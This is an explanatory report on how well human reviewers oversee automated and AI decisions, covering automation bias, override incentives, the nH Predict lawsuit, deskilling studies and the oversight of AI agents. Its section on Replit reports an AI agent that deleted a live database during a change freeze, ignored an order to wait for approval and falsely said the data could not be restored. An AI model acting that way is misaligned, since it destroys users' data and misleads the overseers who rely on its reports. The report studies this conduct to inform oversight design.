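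### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Checking a file always takes effort, but it changes the outcome only if the system was wrong. Suppose the officer reads 50 files a day and the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. The chance that a day's files contain no errors is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. If the bank installs a system that is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, the chance rises to 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 per cent, so on most days she reads 50 files carefully and changes nothing.

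A reviewer may reasonably conclude that her time is better spent elsewhere. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explains complacency by attention: both experts and beginners monitor a reliable system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. For Skitka's students, the competing task was the moving target, which needed constant correction, while the gauges seldom needed a response.

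The officer's experience can also mislead her about how often the system is wrong. Nobody tells her when she approves a wrong refusal, so her trust grows after a month without a discovered error, whether the system made no errors or she missed them all.

This worsens the break-even problem from the previous section, because a more accurate system requires a better reviewer but also gives the reviewer less reason to look for errors.

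### Explanations that mislead

Organisations often add an explanation to the output so that reviewers can check the reasoning. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 220 clinicians, who chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. Some descriptions came with a machine-learning recommendation and one of several forms of explanation. A panel of expert psychopharmacologists set the standard for a correct choice.

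The clinicians were not significantly more accurate with the recommendations than when choosing alone. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, they were significantly less accurate than when choosing alone, apparently because the explanation made bad advice easier to accept.

An explanation can lead a reviewer to defer to the system without containing anything false. If the screen gives "two missed payments in three years" as the reason for refusing the translator, the officer can check the credit file and find two missed payments. She has verified the explanation but not the decision, because the explanation leaves out the hospital letter. A person who had to justify the refusal from scratch might have looked into why the payments were missed.

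Language models could worsen this problem, since they can write a confident paragraph about any file. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than an answer deserves, but found no direct test among the studies it reviewed. To test it, researchers would have to vary the fluency of wrong answers while keeping their content the same.

### Fifty cases or five hundred

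An officer with 400 working minutes in a day can give eight minutes to each of 50 cases. If the bank sends her 500 cases, she has 48 seconds for each.

Suppose it takes four minutes to read an applicant's documents and compare them with the bank statements. With 50 cases, she can do this for everyone and still have half of her day left. With 500, she can do it for at most 100 people, and only if she approves the other 400 without opening them. If nothing on the screen tells her which files to open, she will read only about a fifth of the files that contain an error. The share of errors she corrects therefore cannot exceed:

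400 / (500 × 4) = 0.2, or 20 per cent

The bank can raise that limit by sending the reviewer fewer cases, making the documents quicker to read, or giving her a reliable sign of which cases are doubtful. Greater scepticism or skill on her part would not raise it.

A lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna alleges far shorter reviews. The plaintiffs say that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* links the public scrutiny of PxDx to a 2023 report by the news organisation ProPublica, which alleged that Cigna used the tool to deny thousands of claims, at times in seconds.

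Cigna is fighting the lawsuit and has publicly described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for routine procedures. Approving routine claims quickly is easy to defend because it harms no patient, but a one-second denial is harder to defend if a doctor has to sign it. If the allegation is true, automation bias doesn't explain the denials, because nobody can read a patient's record in a second, whether or not they trust the software.

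### What an override costs the reviewer

An approval usually takes one click, while an override often needs a written reason or a supervisor's consent. If the officer with 500 cases needs eight minutes to write up an override, she loses the time she would have spent on ten other cases. If she overrode 25 refusals in a day, the write-ups would take 200 minutes and leave her about 25 seconds for each of the remaining 475 cases.

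She may also expect more blame for an override that turns out badly than for an approval that does. Let q be the probability, in her view, that the output is wrong. Let A be the blame she expects for approving a wrong output, B the blame for overriding a correct one, and W the burden of the paperwork, all on the same scale. If she considers only her own interests, she overrides when qA, the blame she expects from approving, is greater than (1 − q)B + W, the blame and trouble she expects from overriding. This rearranges to:

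q > (B + W) / (A + B)

If a wrong approval and a wrong override each bring the reviewer ten units of blame, and there is no paperwork, she overrides whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If overriding also requires paperwork that she minds as much as two units of blame, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. If the blame for a wrong approval then falls to two units, because she can say that she followed the system, the threshold becomes 12 / 12, or 100 per cent, so she has nothing to gain from correcting an error even when she is certain of it.

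The EDPS describes how some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides in Poland's profiling of job seekers. Such conditions raise the threshold for overriding the algorithm. Advisers who accepted the algorithm's category could point to the algorithm if anyone objected, but those who changed it had no guideline to point to and might have had to explain themselves to a manager who did not want the change.

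Holding people accountable for their decisions does not automatically correct the imbalance. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automation that sometimes failed. Pilots whom the researchers held accountable for their performance did no better than the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. This does not mean that feeling accountable made them check more, since careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

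The formula leaves out conscience, which matters in work with people. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County dropped about a third of the "mandatory" investigations, although doing so required a supervisor's approval. Requiring paperwork only for overrides discourages them, but staff may still override the system when they believe a family's welfare is at stake.

### The nH Predict case

Targets can push staff to follow a prediction more directly than paperwork does. The outcome of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, depends partly on whether the company set such targets.

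The case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide older Americans' federal health cover. Since July 2019, the company naviHealth has managed care after hospital stays for UnitedHealth's members, and UnitedHealth bought it in 2020. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. According to the families' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the software compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients.

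The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT that UnitedHealth had pressed its medical staff to follow the algorithm. A news report reposted by the AI Incident Database describes internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length nH Predict projected. Brown (2023), also relying on STAT, adds that staff could be disciplined or dismissed for missing the target.

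For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average rather than to each patient, she had more freedom in any one case, but keeping one patient for three extra days would have meant cutting three days from other patients' stays. Either way, the target would have given her a reason unrelated to the patient to agree with the estimate.

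In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about the target and the discipline. A company spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called the tool a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need.

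The company's fullest account of the process is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physiotherapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who decide under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

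The same document acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of their next review of a patient's need for care, though it says the final choice rests on their clinical judgement. So the estimate can influence when a case reaches a physician, even if the physician never sees the estimate. A patient reviewed on day 15 could face a denial earlier than one reviewed on day 25. Whether this led to wrong denials depends on how independently the physicians judged the cases, and the dispute over targets is relevant to how freely the coordinators referred them.

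The complaint's best-known figure, a 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict, is the alleged share of appealed denials that insurers or judges reversed. It does not show how often denials are wrong overall, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12 per cent of denied requests for prior approval, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. If every successful appeal exposed a mistake, at least about 10 per cent of all denials were wrong, but nobody knows how many of the 88 per cent that patients did not contest were also wrong. The complaint's claim that only 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal comes from a study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

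A US Senate investigation found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using a new contractor, naviHealth, and new software, nH Predict. Because the company introduced both at the same time, the increase alone cannot show which of them caused it.

No court has decided whether nH Predict was used to deny care. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of its care coordinators since November 2017, along with documents from its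 internal AI review board. The company did not have to disclose the software's source code. The personnel records are probably more useful for understanding deference, since they could show whether a coordinator who departed from the software's estimate was penalized.

The case is still at an early stage, and the court has not yet decided whether the families can sue on behalf of other patients. The District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request this and listed the case as ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip because the judge asked both sides in September to propose new deadlines, according to the District Court's *Minute Entry* (2026). She also let the company add a defence. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) identifies it as the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits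 over prices filed with a regulator.

### Psychology or job design?

The laboratory results show that people defer even when no employer pushes them to. Skitka's students had no quota or manager, yet they still followed most of the wrong instructions. The radiologists accepted bad advice on images that many of them could have rated correctly.

However, reviewers do not always defer. The European hiring and banking professionals in the previous section followed the AI's preference barely more often than chance, though it cost most of them money, and the Wisconsin judge departed from the risk score's recommendation in about a quarter of cases. Neither the professionals nor the judge had a target for agreeing with the system. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because it suggests a fault in the person's attitude when several mechanisms may be involved. Employers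 then respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

A shortage of time reduces the benefit of training against automation bias. In Skitka's second experiment, students with the usual training resisted about 36 per cent of the wrong instructions, and students who had learned about automation bias resisted about 57 per cent. Suppose that a loan officer catches errors at these rates in the files she reads, and none in the files she does not open. With 500 cases, her time budget lets her read only a fifth of them, so she would catch about 7 per cent of all errors with the usual training and about 11 per cent if she had learned about automation bias.

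| Workload | Errors caught with the usual training | Errors caught after training about automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| 500 cases a day, of which she reads 100 | 7% | 11% |
| 50 cases a day, all of which she reads | 36% | 57% |

Experiments on students are a poor guide to the exact rates for loan officers, and no study described here varied workload, blame and training together in a real office. But the two factors multiply whatever the rates are, so a severe shortage of time limits what training can achieve. A bank that trains its officers but keeps the 500 cases would let almost nine in ten wrong decisions through. In high-volume work, job design is therefore probably the larger cause of deference. Psychology matters more once reviewers have enough time, since the officer who reads all 50 files still misses 43 per cent of the errors after training.

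## Does reliance on AI weaken human judgement over time?

Even with eight minutes for each file, a loan officer may review poorly if she has forgotten how to assess a borrower without a score. She learned to do this by deciding applications herself, but the bank bought its software to reduce the number she decides.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants where computers ran the process and operators watched for faults. Engineers automated because they considered operators unreliable, but they left them the tasks they did not know how to automate. Operators had to monitor the system and take over when it failed, which required skills they had previously kept up by running the plant themselves. After years of monitoring, a once experienced operator might overcorrect, so that the output swung around its target instead of settling. Operators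 would also need more skill than usual when they took over, because something had already gone wrong.

Operators' knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is soon forgotten without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely had to step in. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

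One of the difficulties she described remains even with practice. If a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, the person monitoring it has no obvious standard for judging which of its decisions are wrong.

The part of the argument about knowledge applies to a loan officer, but the part about physical control does not, because she does not have to stabilise a chemical process within seconds. She gets less feedback than the plant operator, who can see how the plant responds to his actions, because she never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

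### Losing a skill, never learning it, and no longer using it

Long reliance on software can affect reviewers in three ways. An officer who used to read bank statements well may lose the skill. A new officer who has always worked with a score may never learn the skill. A third may still have it but no longer open the statements.

The bank could tell these apart by testing its officers on old files without the score. An officer who has only stopped using her skill would do well on the test but still approve wrong outputs when the score returned. An officer who has lost the skill and one who never learned it would both do badly, and the bank could tell them apart only by their earlier results, if it had kept any. The distinction matters because an officer who never learned to read a bank statement needs teaching, while one who has stopped looking may need a different workload or incentives.

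### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Doctors look especially for adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. Patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but the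 study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it.

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory result, so the Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

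| Doctors | Detection before AI | Detection without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Poland) | 28.4% | 22.4%, while still using AI for other patients |
| 6 experienced (Norway) | 28.3% | 27.2%, after the AI was withdrawn |
| 7 inexperienced (Norway) | 31.9% | 36.3%, after the AI was withdrawn |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five more often, and two about as often.

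The trial does not rule out a loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors had also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. Three of the inexperienced doctors carried out only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. That group's first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss.

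Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline that occurs during use and disappears afterwards would look more like a change of habit than a lost skill. Another study they cite found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who has become used to searching less may miss an adenoma she would recognise if she looked at it, though neither trial measured this directly.

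Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. Doctors who were already good at detection improved faster than before. Gains from three years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill in this study too, so the colonoscopy research leaves the long-term effect uncertain.

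### Learning a task with AI at hand

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work, which is a separate question from whether doctors lose skills they already have. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

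The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27. This is about 15 per cent of the available points, though the paper gives the gap as 17 per cent. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports in a summary that the averages were 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to a reviewer's job. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI had run into one. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing these errors.

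How programmers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. These groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

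The session took about an hour, and the researchers told participants to work as fast as they could. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The experiment therefore tested experienced people learning a new tool in a hurry, and it can't show what happens to a trainee over two years.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI. Most of that gain lasted a week. Participants who used the assistant to explain things gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when working alone. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved performance at the time but lowered it afterwards, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of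 hints. So the likely danger for a trainee is an assistant that gives the answer, as a score with "refuse" next to it does.

### When people stop looking for errors

Students in Skitka's experiments followed wrong instructions on their first day with an automated aid, so the experiments don't show whether months of good experience make people worse at catching errors. Spatola (2026) summarises his own research on this question in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. He found that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

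Spatola's article gives a reason to expect that reliance on AI weakens judgement, but it does not indicate by how much, because it omits the number of participants and the size of the effect. Spatola describes a reduced ability to detect errors, but people who were still able to detect errors would also miss them if they had stopped checking. Only a test without the AI system could distinguish between these explanations.

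### An accounting firm that forgot how to do its work

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European firm where all three effects seem to have occurred. The firm did accounting for other companies and had to track how their buildings, machines and vehicles lost value over time. This was difficult because the country's tax rules treated the loss of value differently from its accounting rules. From 2008 a program made the calculations and produced the tax reports. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system that could not do this.

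Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. The accountants had not recorded the differences between the two sets of rules, because they had not known the old program had done this for them. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier to trace the error and correct the reports.

One accountant with long experience of this work told the researchers that she now felt unsure how to do it. Two colleagues who had joined around the time the program arrived had never learned to handle the more difficult cases. While the program was in use, the accountants also stopped checking its reports before sending them to the tax agency, although they were legally responsible for the reports. When the agency asked questions, one accountant pasted in the answers the program suggested.

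The firm had taken some precautions. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used that function. The firm also sent one employee to outside courses so that she could keep everyone else up to date, but a colleague recalled often not listening when she trained them because the software already handled the rules. The employee who took the courses left soon after the firm dropped the program.

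Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. The program saved time, so the accountants paid less attention to the task. As their skills faded, the task became harder to do without the program, so they had more reason to rely on it. Managers saw faster work and no errors, so they had no reason to insist on training. The program's reliability made this worse, because a few visible mistakes might have kept the accountants checking its work.

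The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, some of them held five years after the change. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the firm began using the program. The researchers chose the case because they had come across the lost skills while investigating something else, so it cannot show how often such losses happen. The program was conventional accounting software, probably much closer to fixed rules than to a language model. The accountants eventually relearned the work by doing it in spreadsheets, but only slowly and after clients had begun to question the firm's figures.

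### From single skills to judgement in general

None of these studies measured how well people judge a whole case like the translator's. Finding a polyp is mostly visual search, and the programmers answered questions about one code library. A loan officer has to weigh a hospital letter against two missed payments. She might keep or lose that ability regardless of whether she can still calculate a debt ratio.

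Claims that AI weakens thinking in general rely largely on surveys. Shen and Tamkin mention one in which frequent AI users showed weaker critical thinking, and another in which office workers reported making less effort when they used AI. The first result could arise because people who dislike careful thinking use AI more. The second is about effort, and people who make less effort now may still be able to make more later. People are also bad at noticing their own decline. The accountants did not notice theirs for seven years, so a survey during that time would probably not have detected it.

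A lender could run a much better test by randomly assigning half of its new officers to work with scores for a year and half to work without them. Both groups would then judge the same old files, whose outcomes the lender knows. Some files would have no score and others a wrong one. None of the research described here has done this with officials or loan officers. The evidence so far supports the claim that people can lose, or fail to learn, the skills for a particular task when software does it for them, but it does not establish that using AI makes people worse at judging in general.

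### Skills people can afford to lose

People have let tools replace their skills throughout history, usually without regret. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite typing, which replaced handwriting, and automatic gearboxes, which spared drivers from learning to change gear. They add that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time away from learning a useful one. A loan officer who no longer calculates debt ratios by hand may have more time to talk to borrowers.

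The World Economic Forum's 2026 opinion article *The oversight paradox* replies that AI is different because it is changing expert work within months, whereas the calculator took a generation to dull mental arithmetic. Speed does make it harder for employers to adapt, but the more important difference is that people are still expected to check the AI's work. A cashier's lost arithmetic hurts no customer because nobody asks her to check the calculator's sums in her head, but the bank does ask its officer to check the model. Gaube and colleagues point out that a person can intervene effectively only if she understands when intervention is needed and has the power to carry it out.

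Even a modest loss of skill can make a reviewer useless as a safeguard. In the earlier example, the system gets 500 of 10,000 loan applications wrong. An officer who corrects half of these errors but wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions removes 250 errors and adds 190, a net reduction of 60. If she loses a fifth of her ability to spot errors, she corrects 40 per cent of them, or 200, and the net reduction shrinks to 10. If she corrects fewer than 38 per cent, she adds more errors than she removes. The Polish colonoscopy study found a relative fall of roughly a fifth, though nothing suggests that loan officers would lose skill at the same rate.

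The bank might decide to stop relying on individual review and have a committee monitor the model's results instead. The officer's lost skill would then matter less, but the bank would still need some of it. In Europe, if the bank refuses the translator automatically, it generally has to let her ask for human intervention, so someone must still be able to assess her file.

### Where will future reviewers come from?

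An experienced officer's skills may fade gradually, but the bank loses them all when she retires. It then has to replace her with someone who learned the work elsewhere or on the job. Junior officers have traditionally learned on routine applications, which are also the easiest to automate.

Pedersen and colleagues cite research showing how much practice a demanding skill can take. Trainee doctors began to find more adenomas after about 140 supervised colonoscopies, and the researchers estimated that adequate detection required 325 in male patients and 539 in female patients. There is no comparable figure for loan officers, but suppose a trainee must decide 500 applications before she can review a model's decisions competently. At 10 a day, this takes her 50 working days. If software decides 95 per cent of the applications and her share falls accordingly, she gets one every two days and needs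 1,000 working days, or more than four years. The applications left for her are also likely to be the hardest, so she would have to start with cases that used to go to her seniors.

The bank could instead have trainees learn by reviewing the software's decisions. The World Economic Forum article gives a reason to doubt that this works: a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. Bainbridge's argument supports this doubt, because a reviewer who confirms a proposal does not practise reaching a conclusion from the evidence. The Allegheny child welfare workers who resisted wrong scores had also learned their work before the tool was introduced.

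However, AI doesn't have to deprive trainees of practice. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of patients while the AI was on, up from 31.9 per cent, and showed no significant loss after it was removed. They still held the instrument and examined the whole bowel themselves while the software pointed out possible polyps. A junior loan officer could work in a similar way by deciding each application before seeing the score, though she would learn nothing from applications that the software decides without her.

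Banks have little financial reason to preserve this kind of training. The training takes staff time now, while the benefit comes years later and may go to a competitor that hires the officer away. Each bank can save money by hiring reviewers trained elsewhere, but if every bank does this, the supply shrinks as older officers retire. This is a prediction from incentives, and no study described here has followed junior caseworkers long enough to test it. The shortage would also be slow to appear, because for years banks would still employ people who learned to assess borrowers before the software arrived.

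## What changes when AI agents act on data themselves?

So far the bank's software has produced a score or a refusal, and a loan officer has had a chance to review it. An AI agent can handle the translator's whole application. It opens her file, orders a credit report, compares the missed payments with her bank statements, and writes and sends the refusal, choosing the order of these steps itself. A year later the same agent may decide that the bank no longer needs her application and delete it, along with the hospital letter.

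### From access control to action control

Organisations have traditionally protected data by controlling who may see it. A loan officer's password opens only her own customers' files. Once she opens a file, the bank relies on her contract, her training and the slow pace at which one person can misuse files.

An agent allowed to read the translator's file can, without further permission, infer from the hospital letter that she has a chronic illness and combine this with her card payments to a pharmacy. It needs tools, such as an email account or a database connection, to share the result with the bank's insurance branch, change her risk category or delete the letter. The bank has probably given it these tools too, because it needs them to do its job.

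Darapaneni and colleagues present an exercise in which a hospital platform's agent reads patients' records and drafts referral messages. One message includes details of a different patient, whose record the agent had retrieved for context. If the agent was allowed to read both records, a system that checks only access would not flag the error.

They describe an agent's authority as the combination of four sets of permissions. Access control covers the first set, and what they call action control covers the other three. For the translator's bank, the limits could look like this:

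| Permissions | Question | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | What may the agent read? | Loan files, but not insurance files |
| Inference rights | What may it conclude? | The chance of repayment, but nothing about health |
| Tool rights | Which software may it use? | The credit agency's service and standard letters, but not the database's delete function |
| Action rights | What may it bring about? | Loans up to €5,000, with larger ones going to an officer |

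To enforce such limits, a separate program examines each of the agent's tool requests before the tool runs. Under the proposal, this program checks where the instruction came from, whether anyone can undo the action, how much money is involved, whether data would leave the organisation and how much of its budget the agent has used. The bank could set it to allow the request, refuse it or hold it for a person. Inference rights are the hardest to enforce this way, because a model can draw a conclusion without using a tool. The bank would notice a forbidden inference about the translator's health only if it turned up in a note, a message or a score.

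The paper that proposes action control states that no standard yet defines it, and that the main cybersecurity frameworks do not treat an agent as an actor with its own permissions. Parts of the idea are old, however. Databases have long had separate permissions for reading, changing and deleting data, and data protection law already restricts the purposes for which an organisation may use data it holds lawfully. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, Italy's data protection authority was the first to apply such purpose rules to a generative AI service, in a temporary order against ChatGPT in March 2023. The difference with an agent is that one system holds many permissions at once and works out for itself how to combine them.

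### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin disclosed the deletion on 18 July in a post that The Stack reproduces. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The agent had told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did, and The Stack notes that Replit's own documentation described how. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was only a demonstration, though some of the data were real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

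When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked and ignored an order to wait for human approval. This confession is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model writes such an account after the event, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data were recoverable.

The freeze was supposed to prevent changes, but the agent could evidently still make them. Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent that could alter test data could also destroy real data. SaaStr also complained that users could not plan with the agent without exposing their live app to it. Replit responded by separating the databases, restricting the agent to the development copy by default and working on a planning-only mode. These changes limit what the agent can do, so they protect the live data even if it ignores an instruction again.

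### A retention rule applied to two million records

An agent can also delete the wrong data while doing the job its owner gave it. Suppose the translator's bank holds 2 million records. Its retention policy says to delete refused applications after one year and closed accounts after six, unless the customer has an open complaint. Ordinary software can compare dates, but complaints arrive as letters and emails, so the bank has an agent read each file and classify it.

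The agent misclassifies 0.5 per cent of the records. If we assume for simplicity that every mistake concerns a record the bank should have kept, the agent wrongly deletes 2,000,000 × 0.005 = 10,000 records. One of them is the translator's, because the agent classified her emailed complaint as a general enquiry. She loses the evidence for her case, but a routine clean-up does not look much like a decision about her under Article 22.

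Suppose also that the agent marks 400,000 records for deletion, one in 40 of them wrongly. A person could intervene at four points.

| Point | What the person examines | What she can catch | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | The policy and the agent's instructions | A wrong or unclear rule, which would affect every file of one kind | Misreadings of single files |
| A sample of classifications | A few hundred files and the agent's verdicts | A high error rate or a recurring mistake | Most individual errors |
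| The deletion batch | The list and its totals, before anything disappears | A batch that is far too large, or one with files from a category that should be exempt | 10,000 errors among 400,000 similar entries |
| The recovery period | Requests for files that are missing | Errors that somebody notices in time | Errors that nobody notices until the period is over |

The reviewer's sample is more likely to include an error if she draws it only from the records marked for deletion. Among all 2 million records, 0.5 per cent are wrong, so a random sample of 100 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no errors (0.995 to the power of 100). Among the records marked for deletion, 2.5 per cent are wrong, which lowers that chance to about 8 per cent (0.975 to the power of 100). She also has to recognise the errors in her sample, and she would spot the translator's only if she opened the emails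 as well as checking the dates.

A sample of 500 from the deletion list would contain 12 or 13 errors. Correcting them would still leave nearly all of the 10,000 records on the list. Checking the sample protects the other customers only if the reviewer notices what the errors have in common, such as complaints sent by email, and the bank stops the deletions until it has corrected the agent.

The manager who approves the whole batch mainly sees a total. If the agent had marked 1.5 million records, she would probably stop it, but 400,000 may look normal even if 10,000 of them are wrong. Checking all 400,000 records for one minute each would take 6,667 hours, more than three years of one person's working time.

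During a recovery period, the records are out of use, but the bank can still restore them. If 2 per cent of the affected customers need their records in any 30 days, a 30-day period would reveal about 200 errors and a seven-day period about 47. Either number could lead the bank to search for the rest, provided that staff who cannot find a file report it to someone who sees the other reports. A seven-day period is realistic, since Replit's *Data recovery* page lists seven days of history for a live database on one of its plans. A longer period reveals more errors, but the bank also spends longer holding 390,000 records that its policy requires it to delete.

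### How people oversee agents in practice

Most of what researchers know about people supervising agents comes from software development, where agents spread first. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Much of the oversight took place before the agent began. Developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, planned the work with it, and divided the task into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work, and the researchers suspect this was because it finished the small pieces quickly. Developers who noticed trouble during a run often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time.

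The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code, which they found hard because they had not written it and the agent produced so much of it. When they asked for a correction, the agent might change other parts as well, so they had to read everything again. Many took shortcuts by assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating a passed test as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the agent's summary. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent, which the researchers call a sign of automation bias. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

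The developers also checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, while another let the agent work freely on prototypes. These habits may not transfer well to decisions about loans or benefits. A developer can run the code to see whether it works before anyone depends on it, but a welfare officer has no test that shows whether a refusal is right.

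Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has much more data but less detail about each person. At the time of the research, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval of every action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

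Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and fits the behaviour of the developers who reacted when a run took too long. But interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

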